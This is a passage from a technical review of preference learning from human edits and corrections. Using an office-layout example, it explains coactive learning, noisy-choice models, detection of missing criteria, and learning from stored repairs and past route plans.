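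Shivaswamy and Joachims checked whether ordinary behaviour produces improvements, using records of 16 students who answered ten questions with Google. They treated each student's clicks as an edit that moved the clicked results to the top of the list, and compared the old and new rankings using relevance judgements from five other people. The new ranking was better for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%. Most of the rest were ties because the clicks had not changed the order. The pattern held even for students who saw the results in reverse order. A click takes much less thought than rearranging an office, so this is only indirect evidence about deliberate edits, but it supports the idea that small actions usually indicate an improvement.

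In a simulation of search ranking with real relevance data, they compared users whose edits had *α* = 1 with users whose edits had *α* = 0.1. Regret differed by much less than the tenfold difference in the guarantee. Their method also had lower regret over most of the test than a conventional ranking method that they retrained as data arrived, and it took about 30 minutes instead of 20 hours. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) proves a similar limit on regret for corrected robot movements, and the limit holds even when the corrections are improvements only on average.

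### How far to move the weights

Going from layout A to layout B changes the scores for compactness, daylight and desks facing the door by (−1, 0, 3). Adding this change to the stated weights of (1, 1, 0) gives new weights of (0, 1, 3). Layout B now scores 21 and layout A scores 12, so B correctly ranks higher. But one edit that gave up a single point of compactness has reduced its weight to zero, even though the client asked for compactness. The spacious layout now scores 30, so the program would spread the desks across the whole floor.

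A smaller step avoids this. Multiplying the change by 0.2 before adding it gives weights of (0.8, 1, 0.6). Layout B then scores 5.6 + 6 + 3 = 14.6, A scores 6.4 + 6 + 1.2 = 13.6, and the spacious layout scores 12.4. The program now ranks B above A, and compactness still raises a layout's score.

The step size matters here because the program starts with the client's weights, so the step determines how much one edit by the designer counts against the client's original instructions. If all the weights started at zero, as in the proof above, a fixed step of 0.2 would lead to the same proposals as a step of 1, because every weight would be five times smaller and the ranking of the layouts wouldn't change.

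Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, studied several ways to set the step for problems so large that neither the program nor the expert can find the best solution, such as planning a long delivery route. The expert makes a series of small changes, each of which improves the solution by at least a minimum amount *κ*, and stops when no further change seems worth the effort. The aim is to reduce the number of changes, called the edit cost, rather than to limit regret.

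For the office edit, which took three changes, their four rules give very different weights.

| Rule | Step | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Always take a full step | 1 | (0, 1, 3) |
| Multiply the step by the number of changes | 3 | (−2, 1, 9) |
| Move just far enough for B to beat A by 1 | 0.2 | (0.8, 1, 0.6) |
| Move just far enough for B to beat A by the number of changes | 0.4 | (0.6, 1, 1.2) |

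The last two rules calculate the size of the step from the edit. Under the stated weights, B trails A by 1 point, so it has to gain 2 points to win by 1. A full step would gain B (−1)² + 0² + 3² = 10 points on A, so the step needed is 2/10 = 0.2 of a full step.

In theory, the best rule is to multiply the step by the number of changes, even though this rule produced the absurd weight of −2. If the expert makes no mistakes and the program measures every relevant criterion, the full-step rule limits the average number of changes to 2*R*‖*w*\*‖ / (*κ*√*T*), while multiplying the step by the number of changes limits it to 4*R*²‖*w*\*‖² / (*κ*²*T*). The second limit keeps the total number of changes below a fixed amount however long the program runs, because the weights move most after the proposals that needed the most changes.

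Goetschalckx and colleagues tested the rules with simulated experts on three kinds of route planning, and on search results that real people had rated for relevance. The effort-based rule did best in most of the route-planning tests, but it did worst in a noise-free test with four travelling salespeople and came second to the full-step rule on search results. The researchers suspected that heavily edited early proposals had pushed the weights too far. When they limited the expert to between 5 and 15 changes per search, the effort-based rule did much better.

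The two rules that change the weights just far enough to fit the latest edit performed worst overall. They recalculate the step each time, so they fit that edit even if it was a mistake. A step of 0.2 is sensible for the first office edit, but the program shouldn't recalculate the step for every later one. Keeping it fixed would let later edits outweigh a mistaken one.

These methods can also go wrong if the program already scores the edited version above its own proposal, which the theory assumes doesn't happen. Goetschalckx and colleagues suggest looking back through the expert's changes and learning from the last version that scored below the proposal. This is possible only if the log keeps the intermediate versions.

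All of this assumes that the program measures everything the expert cares about. In half of the route-planning tests, the expert also cared about properties that the program didn't measure, so it couldn't learn the expert's preferences perfectly. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) notes that standard coactive learning assumes a complete list of criteria. If the office program didn't measure which way desks face, the update would only lower the weight on compactness, and the program would learn to waste floor space.

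### A test on furniture and floor plans

Erculiani, Dragone and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Layout Synthesis with Constructive Preference Elicitation*, applied coactive learning to a problem close to the office example. Their program arranged 6, 8 or 10 tables, each covering one or two squares, in a room on a 12-by-12 grid. Hard constraints stopped tables from overlapping, kept them away from doors and left space to walk between them. The room's shape changed from round to round, so the program had to learn weights that carried over to new rooms.

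The program scored each arrangement on eight properties. Six were the largest and smallest distances between tables, from tables to the edge of the room, and from tables to inaccessible areas such as internal walls. The other two were the numbers of small and large tables. After each round, the program updated its weights using the full-step rule.

The researchers simulated 20 users with randomly chosen true weights. To represent people with no design experience, they set *α* to 0.1, so an edit only had to recover a tenth of the regret. Each simulated user changed as few of the eight properties as possible to reach that threshold. The users edited the properties themselves, for example by increasing the minimum distance between all tables, rather than individual tables.

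Average regret fell at nearly the same rate with 6, 8 and 10 tables, as long as the program had time to find the best arrangement under its current weights. But the time needed grew steeply with the number of tables, and with 10 it was too long for interactive use. The researchers therefore stopped the search after 5, 10 or 20 seconds and used the best arrangement found by then. Preparing the problem added about two seconds on average. Regret was slightly higher with these limits but fell at a similar pace, so the program could learn from proposals that weren't the best available.

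A second task was closer to editing by hand. The program divided an apartment on a 10-by-10 grid into up to five rooms, and the simulated user edited the plan itself, changing as few squares as possible. This program scored more properties, including the size of each type of room, how square the rooms were, and which room the front door opened into. The results followed the same pattern, with a small loss of quality when the search stopped early.

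Erculiani and colleagues also created simulated users with recognisable tastes. One wanted a café with small tables along the walls, and another wanted an office with larger desks along the walls or in rows. The first proposals scattered the tables around the room, while the final ones matched what each user wanted. For the office, the program learned roughly where the desks should go before it learned their size.

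These results show that the method works with changing rooms, weak edits and imperfect search, but not that it can learn from designers, because no person took part. The program calculated each simulated edit from the user's true weights, every edit was an improvement, and the users cared only about properties on the program's list. The researchers correctly argue that some value of *α* will always fit a user who makes no mistakes, however small the improvements. But the limit on regret grows in proportion to 1/*α*, so a tiny *α* makes the guarantee almost meaningless.

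### Learning without a list of weights

The update rule so far needs a score for each criterion, and text rarely comes with them. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extends coactive learning to language models by replacing the weighted sum with any model that can learn from pairs. In each round, the system drafts a text, receives an improved version, and trains its model to rank the improved version above the draft. The limit on regret keeps the same form, but the part that depended on *R* and the true weights now depends on how quickly the model learns to rank the pairs.

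The researchers simulated the user with a model already trained for the task. On a summarising task, the system improved even when the simulated user rewrote only the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of each draft. In another experiment, on short film reviews, the system kept learning when about 40% of the edits made the text worse. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained system's summaries to the original model's 67% of the time when the system had learned from edits, and 56% of the time when it had learned from comparisons between two drafts.

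The earlier proof in favour of comparisons allows unlimited answers, so it doesn't contradict this result. The simulated editor also had an advantage, because it could supply better text than the system could write, while the comparisons contained only the system's own drafts. With the weakest edits tested, learning from edits was only competitive with learning from comparisons. A designer who rarely improves much on the optimiser's proposals may therefore teach it no faster by editing than by answering comparison questions.

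### Allowing for inconsistent choices

The limit *w* ≥ 1/3 treats the designer's choice as certain. A single careless edit could therefore rule out the true weight for good. The usual remedy is the noisy-choice model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes don't. The probability of choosing an option is

exp(*β* × value of that option) / the sum of exp(*β* × value) over all the options.

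The number *β* measures how consistent the person is. When *β* is 0 they choose at random, and as it grows they become more likely to choose the best option. Jeon and colleagues justify this formula on the grounds that it makes the fewest further assumptions about how someone chooses, if all we know is that their choices come within a certain distance of the best on average.

For the office, keep the stated weights on compactness and daylight fixed at 1 and set *β* to 1. Layout B is worth 3*w* − 1 more than layout A, so the probability of the designer's choice is

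P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(1 − 3*w*)).

Suppose the program considers three possible values of *w* (0, 0.6 and 1) and starts by treating them as equally likely. It then applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the edit under that value of *w* and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

| Possible *w* | Value of B minus value of A | Probability of choosing B | Probability of this *w* after the edit |
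|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.48 |

The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding. The designer probably cares about desks facing the door, but there is still about a 15% chance that they don't and made an inconsistent choice. The average estimate of *w* rises from 0.53 to 0.70. Unlike the coactive update, this calculation does not change the weight on compactness, because the program treated the client's stated weights as correct from the start.

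The answer depends on *β*. With *β* = 5, the probability that *w* is 0 falls to about 0.003, and the other two values are almost equally likely, so the edit works nearly as a strict rule that *w* must be at least 1/3. With *β* = 0, the edit doesn't change the probabilities at all. Choosing *β* therefore means deciding how far to trust a single edit, much like choosing the step size.

The probabilities also depend on which options the designer considered. If the designer had also considered the spacious layout, the probabilities would be 0.16, 0.39 and 0.46. The higher weights become slightly less probable because someone who cared a great deal about the door would have been more likely to choose the spacious layout.

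The noisy-choice model has a more serious weakness when people make the same mistake repeatedly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that it treats every departure from someone's preferences as random noise, even when it is a consistent bias. A second identical edit would change the probabilities in the table to 0.05, 0.36 and 0.59. If the designer were avoiding the printer, each new edit would make the program more confident in the wrong explanation. The paper proposes adjusting *β* so less reliable choices count for less, but this works only if the program can tell which choices are unreliable.

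The model also doesn't describe someone who is still working out what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses this by assuming that a person acts on an estimate of their own preferences, which becomes more accurate over time. Under this assumption, a designer's tenth edit is usually better evidence than their first, so a program that counts them equally gives too much weight to early edits. To correct for this, the program would need to know how quickly the designer is learning, which is hard to judge from a handful of edits.

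## Finding and naming a criterion that nobody listed

Suppose the office program measured only compactness and daylight, but the person also cared which way desks face. Researchers call this misspecification, meaning that none of the preferences the learner can represent matches the person's real one. The program has to detect that a criterion is missing before anyone can work out what it is.

### Why a program with the wrong list still learns

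The program still learns from an edit made for a reason that isn't on its list of criteria. The coactive update needs only a difference in scores, and almost any edit changes the score on some listed criterion. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to them. The robot doesn't measure its distance from people, but it does measure its distance from the table, which the push also reduces, so it learns to stay near the table.

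The same thing can happen in the office. Suppose the program's list contains compactness, daylight and distance from the printer, but not door-facing. The edit raises the printer score by 3, as it did the door-facing score, so the same update gives distance from the printer a weight of 0.6. Layout B then scores 15.8 and layout A 14.8, so the weights fit the edit and the mistake doesn't show. But in the next office, the program will move desks away from the printer, whether or not they face the door.

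Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't prevent this. Suppose the program measures only compactness and daylight, and uses the noisy-choice model with *β* = 1. It considers three possible weights on compactness (0.5, 1 and 2) and keeps the weight on daylight at 1. The probability that the designer would choose B over A is 0.38 under the first weight, 0.27 under the second and 0.12 under the third, so under all three the designer would probably have kept A. Bayes' rule hides this failure by rescaling the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.49, 0.35 and 0.16. The program therefore lowers its estimate of how much compactness matters, when the designer's choice of B is a reason to doubt all three weights.

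### Checking whether any listed preference fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a test for this problem. Most earlier methods fixed *β*, the number that says how consistently a person chooses the better option. The test estimates *β* together with the weights:

1. The program lists candidate weights and candidate values of *β*, and gives every combination a starting probability.
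2. It calculates how probable the person's action is under each combination.
3. It updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule.
4. For each set of weights, it finds the most probable *β*. If this is below a chosen threshold for every set, the program flags the action as one it can't explain.

The table applies this to the office edit. Each entry under *β* is the probability of choosing B over A. If all combinations start out equally likely, the largest entry in a row shows the most probable *β* for that preference.

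| Candidate preference | Value of B minus value of A | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Compactness 1 | −1 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Compactness 2 | −2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | Below 0.001 |
| Compactness 1, desks facing the door 1 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.88 | Above 0.999 |

A program that doesn't measure door-facing has only the first three rows. In each of them the edit is most probable when *β* is 0.1, so the designer seems to be choosing almost at random. Over those three rows, *β* = 0.1 has a probability of 0.62 after one edit, and 0.74 after a second edit with the same effect on the scores. When *β* is that low, the program also learns little about compactness from the edit, because the three weights predict it almost equally well. Adding door-facing to the list gives the program the last row, which explains the edit easily and favours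 a high *β*.

Doubling every weight and halving *β* leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so *β* is meaningful only if the weights have a fixed scale. Bobu and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector at 1, and the office example fixes the weight on daylight.

The test gave the expected pattern of results when 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The program measured the smoothness of the motion, the cup's height above the table and its distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high *β* for the correct weights. When they kept it away from their own bodies, a distance the program didn't measure, the probability was spread over all the candidate weights at the lowest values of *β*.

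The program failed to detect a missing criterion when a listed one happened to change along with it. After the researchers changed the starting position, some people who were steering away from their own bodies also kept the cup well clear of the laptop. The program inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. The printer would cause the same failure in the office, where *β* would stay high and the program would not flag a missing criterion.

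People can also look inconsistent when the list of criteria is complete. The program added up the cup's height at every point of the motion, so the ideal demonstration lowered the cup to table level immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, and a single demonstration often failed to identify the right weights, but all 12 together did.

### The test during a correction

A robot that someone is pushing has to respond immediately, and calculating the probability of every combination takes too long. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate *β* from the person's effort:

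*β* = *k* / (2*λ*(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*\*‖²)).

Here *u* is the push, *u*\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the listed criteria by the same amount, *k* is the number of directions in which a push can act, and *λ* sets how much effort counts. Someone who wants the arm nearer the table would push straight down, so *u* and *u*\* are almost equal and *β* is large. A mostly sideways push that also lowers the arm a little gives a small *β*, because a much gentler push would have lowered the arm by the same amount.

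The researchers had recorded pushes for which they knew whether the robot measured the relevant criterion. The program uses those recordings to turn *β* into a probability that the listed criteria explain the new push, then multiplies the usual change in the weights by a factor based on that probability. It learns normally when the criteria explain the push, and otherwise learns almost nothing. A layout program could make a similar comparison. Suppose a designer turns three desks and the layout becomes one point less compact. If shifting one desk would have reduced compactness by the same amount, the designer probably wanted something else.

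Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who had never used the robot arm. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot measured the relevant criterion in only one task of each pair. Everyone did all four tasks with both the new method and a standard method that learned fully from every push.

When the robot lacked the relevant criterion, the new method left its motion significantly closer to the intended one (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the criterion, neither measure differed significantly between the methods (p = 0.9991 and p = 0.1584). Participants also reported significantly less unintended learning with the new method, but their ratings of how well the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly.

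The result is good evidence that the test reduces false learning under these conditions, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers told participants what to correct and showed them the motion to aim for, and the robot had only a few criteria to confuse with one another. In the tasks with a missing criterion, the robot avoided learning the wrong thing but never learned what people were trying to teach it.

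### When a missing criterion looks like noise

A longer list makes it less likely that a criterion is missing, but it also makes a missing one harder to detect. If the office program measured forty things, at least one would probably have improved when the designer turned the desks. Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. They note that with a rich set of candidate preferences, one may explain the edit fairly well, so the effect of the missing criterion looks like slight noise in the person's behaviour.

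The solution is to collect more edits from more varied situations. Distance from the printer may explain an edit in one office and distance from the kitchen an edit in another, but with enough edits, no single set of weights on the listed criteria will explain them all.

A low *β* can also come from a wrong response model rather than a missing criterion, so a designer who makes edits in several clumsy steps could trigger the test even when the list of criteria is complete. And when a criterion is missing, the test doesn't show which one. The 2018 paper stated that a robot should ideally identify the unknown criterion and add it to its list, and most of the later work tries to do that.

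### Asking for a reason

One approach is to ask the person. *Coactive Critiquing* extends coactive learning by having the program sometimes ask why an edited version is better than its proposal. Asking after every edit would be tiresome, so the program asks only when it can find no weights that rank all the edited versions to date above the proposals they replaced.

Suppose the program measures compactness and daylight. The designer first pushes two desks together, which raises compactness by 1, and then turns three desks towards the door, which lowers it by 1. Neither edit changes daylight. The first edit requires a positive weight on compactness and the second a negative one, so the program prompts the designer to explain the second. The designer answers that people should be able to see who comes in. The program adds a score for desks facing the door, with an initial weight of zero, and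 then applies the usual update.

The order of the edits matters because the program always asks about the latest one. Had the designer turned the desks first, a negative weight on compactness would have explained that edit, so the program wouldn't have asked about it. It would have asked about the second edit instead, which compactness explains. Asking about both conflicting edits would be safer. A single careless edit can also leave a conflict that no new criterion resolves, and the program might then ask a question after every edit. The researchers didn't run into this in their tests, and a more elaborate rule that estimated whether noise had caused the conflict did no better.

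The method has the same limit on average regret as coactive learning, except that each edit's slack term *ξ* becomes *ξ* + *η*, where *η* is the part of the edit's improvement that comes from criteria not yet on the list. If the true weight on door-facing is 0.6, the edit from A to B gains 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 from door-facing, so *η* is 1.8 until the program adds that criterion and zero afterwards. If *η* stayed at 1.8 in every round and *α* were 0.4, the limit would be at least 4.5 however many edits the designer made.

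The researchers tested the method on 20 simulated users in each of two tasks. In an artificial task with 50 relevant criteria, the program started with two of them. The median user's loss reached zero after 41 rounds, by which point the program had added about 30 criteria. Ordinary coactive learning reached zero in 11 rounds when it had all 50 criteria from the start, but never reached it with 80% of them or fewer. In a trip-planning task with 127 criteria, the program started with 25. From round 50 onwards, it did about as well as ordinary coactive learning with a fixed 60% of the criteria, although it had added only about 20.

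These simulated users always answered with a criterion they really held, though not always the most important one. The researchers also assumed that an interface could turn each answer into something a program can calculate. Asking why is most useful when the person can say what improved and the program can measure it. For example, a designer may sincerely reply that the new layout feels calmer, but the program can't use that answer until someone finds a way to score calmness.

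### Teaching a criterion by example

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), people demonstrate the missing property. When a correction gives a low *β*, the robot asks for feature traces. In each trace, the person moves the robot from a position with a lot of the unknown property to one with little of it. To teach closeness to a laptop, someone would start with the arm above the laptop and move it away, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights.

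For the office, a designer might start with all ten desks facing the door and turn them away one by one. This gives 11 layouts, including the first, and each should have more of the property than every later one, so there are 55 comparisons. The traces in the robot experiments averaged 39 positions, or 741 comparisons each. A system can therefore learn a criterion from a few traces when it would otherwise need to ask a great many separate questions.

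A neural network then learns a score between 0 and 1 that decreases along each trace. The training allows for small mistakes in the order, and pushes all the starting points towards one score and all the end points towards another. The program adds the new score to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the correction it couldn't explain to set the weight.

An expert who knew the method first taught the robot three criteria in this way. The resulting preferences were closer to the true ones than those an older method learned from complete demonstrations, whatever the amount of data. The comparison was fair to the older method, which received longer recordings and also had the known criteria.

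The researchers then asked 12 people to teach the same three criteria with ten traces each, using a simulator because of the pandemic. The scores people taught were far more accurate than random ones and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.0964), though a test with so few people could easily have missed a real difference. All 12 had a technical background and, more importantly, the researchers told them which criterion to teach. Someone who has just corrected a robot or moved a desk may not know clearly which property they wanted, and the researchers doubt that people could give traces for something as abstract as comfort.

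The network can also learn the wrong property from a correct trace. When it received both the positions and the rotations of the robot's parts, it picked up accidental patterns, so the researchers gave it only one or the other. That choice already tells the network whether the property depends on position or rotation. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended the method so that people can teach each criterion separately, before any correction has failed, and then teach how the criteria combine.

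### Moving the objects instead of the robot

Dragging a robot arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture, the length of its path and its distance from everything else on the table, so any of these could explain the correction. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, published in October 2026, introduces a method called FERRET that rules out many of these explanations by holding the motion fixed. The robot repeats the same movement while the person rearranges the scene until that movement is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, nothing about the motion can explain the correction. Moving the office printer while leaving the desks in place worked on the same principle.

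FERRET learns from traces of either type. The researchers built several models for it. The simplest, the Relational model, describes each object by its type, its attributes (such as open, fragile or hot) and its position relative to the robot's hand. It therefore represents moving a laptop 20 centimetres to the left the same way as moving the hand 20 centimetres to the right.

In the most informative test, a cup stood beside a laptop, and the robot had to avoid only the laptop. When the traces moved only the robot, no model learned that the laptop was the reason. All of them assigned a high cost to the area where the laptop and cup had first stood, so the robot would have kept avoiding that area even after someone moved the laptop. When the traces moved the laptop and left the cup in place, the Relational model learned a cost close to the true one. Two models that had to infer the relations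 between objects assigned a high cost to too wide an area, and the older feature-trace method couldn't link the cost to the laptop.

In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The two models that had marked too wide an area did better here, with almost no error when the cup was closed. So the Relational model isn't the best choice for every preference.

The laptop-and-cup result shows that scene edits can settle a question that robot corrections leave open. But the researchers generated all the traces themselves and ran no user study, so nobody knows whether people would think to move the laptop, or would leave the cup where it was. They also entered the object types and attributes by hand, and FERRET can identify laptops as relevant only because the laptops were already labelled.

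### Naming the criterion in words

Newer systems often use language to help find or name a criterion. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that looks for criteria people neglected while demonstrating a task. If someone always keeps a cup upright but moves it past a laptop at widely varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have had too much else to think about. The robot says which criterion it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations.

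In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, new demonstrations improved the learned preferences by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot named the criterion. They made the preferences slightly worse when people received no guidance (−0.018) or only watched the robot's current behaviour (−0.016). The differences were significant but small, and the robot always named the right criterion because the researchers had chosen it. *Asking Smarter Questions* presents a successor method that asks people for comparisons instead of new demonstrations and tells them which criterion to focus on. In simulation, the method improved results by up to 30.8% over standard questioning when it asked few questions and used the earlier demonstrations to decide what to ask about.

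Both methods start from a list of candidate criteria. They can show that someone neglected the laptop, but not that the list is missing a criterion. A language model can write a longer list, but the added criteria bring back the problem of accidental explanations.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) goes further and lets people change the list with typed corrections. Its system, FLEX, gives each correction to a language model, which can make three changes:

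- It can add a criterion and write the code that measures it. If someone types that the robot shouldn't spill coffee on their laptop, the new criterion is distance from the laptop.
- It can generalise a criterion, for example from laptops to all electronic devices.
- It can remove criteria that seem irrelevant to the task.

The program then learns the weights from demonstrations. ALGAE, an earlier system from 2024, could only add criteria. In seven simulated navigation tests, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour, and ALGAE scored between 0.59 and 1.00. Starting with an exhaustive list and deleting whatever looked irrelevant gave scores as low as 0.43, so a long list does not remove the need to find the right criterion.

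Twelve people then typed corrections for simulated robots that carried coffee, a candle or a bowling ball. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on performing the task, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences. The researchers had set the preferences in advance, which were easy to guess: keep coffee away from electronics, flames away from paper, and heavy things away from glass.

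For office layouts, a program that can remove criteria would need a safeguard. If a designer writes that people should see the door, without mentioning daylight, the program shouldn't delete the daylight criterion that the client asked for. Generalising is also risky, since a preference for facing the main door may not extend to the storeroom door.

FLEX depends on the language model's common sense, which the researchers say fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. FLEX should therefore work better for shared conventions than for private habits. A designer who mentions feng shui has probably given the model enough to write a score for facing the door, because many books and websites describe that rule. A dispatcher's reason for always sending the same driver to one street may not appear in any text, and the dispatcher may no longer remember it.

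## Learning habits and style from accumulated edits

A program can repeat a dispatcher's choice without knowing the reason for it. If a driver has covered the same street on forty Mondays, the program can propose that driver for the forty-first. Several methods work this way, generalising from many past edits or accepted plans instead of weighting a list of criteria. Some store each repair with the situation it suited, some estimate how often people make each choice, and some describe a person's style in words. However, a program that learns this way may keep copying a choice after the reason for it has gone.

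### Storing repairs and reusing them

Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution. *CABINS* (Miyashita and Sycara, 1994) uses it to schedule jobs on factory machines. Finishing one late job sooner may leave other half-made products waiting longer, and whether that is worthwhile can depend on the customer, how busy the factory is and many other factors. Miyashita and Sycara thought this trade-off was too complicated to write down in advance, so their program, also called CABINS, collects examples of the trade-off instead.

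The user starts with a complete schedule and repairs one activity at a time, for instance by moving it earlier or swapping it with another. CABINS calculates the effects on lateness and unfinished stock. The user rates how much each effect matters, decides whether the result is acceptable, and tries another repair if it isn't. CABINS stores a case containing the state of the schedule, every repair the user tried, their effects and the user's verdicts. Rejected repairs are worth keeping because they show which trade-offs the user won't accept.

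When CABINS works alone, it uses the stored cases to choose a repair and then to predict whether the user would accept the result. It scores how similar each case is to the new problem, adds up the scores for each repair among the nearest cases, and chooses the repair with the highest total. In an example from Miyashita and Sycara, three of the five nearest cases moved an activity earlier, with similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The other two swapped activities, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.75. CABINS would therefore choose the swap, by 1.55 to 1.2, although relying on the single nearest case or a majority vote would have moved the activity earlier.

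A layout program could store the change from layout A to layout B in the same way, and offer to turn the desks in the next similar room. It wouldn't need a score for desks facing the door, but it would still need some properties to judge whether two rooms are similar. If the door's position weren't one of them, the program might turn the desks to face the same wall in a room whose door is on the opposite side.

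In the main tests of CABINS, a set of rules replaced the human user, so the researchers could choose an objective, hide it from CABINS and check whether the program had learned it. One version of the rules was based only on lateness, and the other on lateness plus unfinished stock. Each produced about 1,100 cases from 30 scheduling problems, and CABINS then repaired 30 new schedules. In all six groups of problems, CABINS did better on each objective when it had learned from the version of the rules based on that objective.

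The cases mattered, because choosing repairs at random failed to improve about 90% of the schedules. CABINS also matched simulated annealing, a standard search method that tries random changes, in about a quarter of the time, even though the researchers had given simulated annealing the objective directly. Adding more cases brought smaller and smaller improvements, and about 1,000 seemed the best compromise between quality and speed. That is a lot of repairs for one person to make and judge, and a person would be less consistent than a set of rules.

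### Repairs from a hospital ward

*Storing and Adapting Repair Experiences in Employee Rostering* (Petrovic, Beddoe and Vanden Berghe, 2003) applied the idea to staff rosters. Later work on the method used real decisions from an eye ward at the Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham. The ward's roster starts as a list of the shifts each nurse would like, and this list breaks many of the ward's rules. Each stored case pairs a broken rule with the repair an expert made, such as giving a nurse a different shift or swapping two nurses.

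Suppose an early shift has no qualified nurse. The program finds the most similar past shortage, lists every repair of the same type that the current roster allows, and chooses the one most like the stored repair. Beddoe and Petrovic give an example in *A novel approach to finding feasible solutions to personnel rostering problems*. The stored repair used a registered nurse who was free that day and already had work for 85% of her available hours. Two nurses on the new roster have the same qualifications and are free, one with work for 80% of her hours and the other for 100%. The program chooses the nurse at 80% because her workload is closer to 85%.

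Beddoe and Petrovic gave the program 200 repairs from two four-week periods and tested it on a new roster with 62 broken rules. The versions that used stored repairs kept 91 to 96% of the nurses' preferred shifts, compared with 60 to 64% for versions that made random repairs. The program had no instruction to respect those preferences. It copied the experts, who had respected them when making the repairs.

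But stored repairs alone never produced a valid roster in ten attempts. Repairing one broken rule would break another, and the program would keep applying the same repair to the same problem. When the researchers temporarily blocked recently used repairs or cases, the program found a valid roster in at least nine attempts out of ten. They acknowledge that random repair is a weak comparison, since any sensible program would include some explicit protection for nurses' preferences.

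Stored repairs can also show what an expert pays attention to. *Selecting and weighting features using a genetic algorithm* (Beddoe and Petrovic, 2006) describes a search for the properties of a roster that best predict which repair the expert will choose. The search made predictions more accurate, reduced the number of properties the program had to store, and showed their relative importance. A large weight suggests where to look for a missing criterion, though the expert may not value the weighted property itself. Beddoe, Petrovic and Li (2009), in *A hybrid metaheuristic case-based reasoning system for nurse rostering*, add that the order in which a program repairs broken rules can greatly affect the quality of the roster, which is another reason to log the order of edits.

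### Learning routes from past plans

Canoy, Bucarey and colleagues (2021) observed in *Learn-n-Route* that route planners usually change the routes their software proposes or adapt an old plan that worked. Planners may know where drivers like to have lunch or which customers prefer an early visit. The *Learn-n-Route* method extends *Vehicle routing by learning from historical solutions* (Canoy and Guns, 2019) and needs only the finished plans. It counts how often each stop followed each of the others and turns the counts into probabilities.

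Suppose a van has left a bakery ten times and could have gone next to any of four places, but has never gone straight to the clinic. A probability of zero would rule out that leg for good, so the program adds 1 to every count before calculating the probabilities. It then uses the negative natural logarithm of each probability as the cost of that leg.

| Next stop after the bakery | Times in past plans | Probability | Cost |
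|---|---|---|---|
| School | 6 | 7/14 = 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Hotel | 3 | 4/14 = 0.29 | 1.25 |
| Garage | 1 | 2/14 = 0.14 | 1.95 |
| Clinic | 0 | 1/14 = 0.07 | 2.64 |

Common choices are cheap and rare ones are expensive. The logarithm matters because the probability of a whole route is the product of the probabilities of its legs, while route-planning software adds up costs. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

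−ln(*p*₁ × *p*₂) = −ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂.

A route with two legs of probability 0.5 has a probability of 0.25 and a cost of 1.39. One with legs of 0.9 and 0.2 has a probability of 0.18 and a cost of 1.71. The route with the lowest cost is therefore the most probable one, and a company can find it with its existing software by replacing the distances with these costs.

The calculation assumes that the next stop depends only on the current one. Canoy and colleagues also tried a version that took the previous stop into account. It was better at assigning customers to the right vehicles, but its predictions of which stop followed which were about as accurate. It also took more than 2,000 seconds per plan, while the simpler version took less than one second.

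The researchers tested the method on 201 daily plans that a small transport company had made over nine months. Of its 73 customers, 14 appeared almost every day and 30 appeared on ten days or fewer. The learned routes were closer to the planners' own than routes based only on distance, even when the set of customers changed. The researchers conclude that planners would need to make fewer changes by hand, but they estimated this from the differences between the predicted and actual plans, without having planners edit the new routes.

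A program based solely on past plans can only imitate them, so Canoy and colleagues also describe a version that mixes the learned probabilities with probabilities that favour short distances. One setting controls the mix, and at its extremes the program uses only the learned probabilities or only the distance-based ones.

### The Amazon routing challenge

In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a much larger test of this idea, the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge. They asked teams to predict the order in which experienced drivers would visit their stops, and released 6,112 past routes with an average of 148 stops each.

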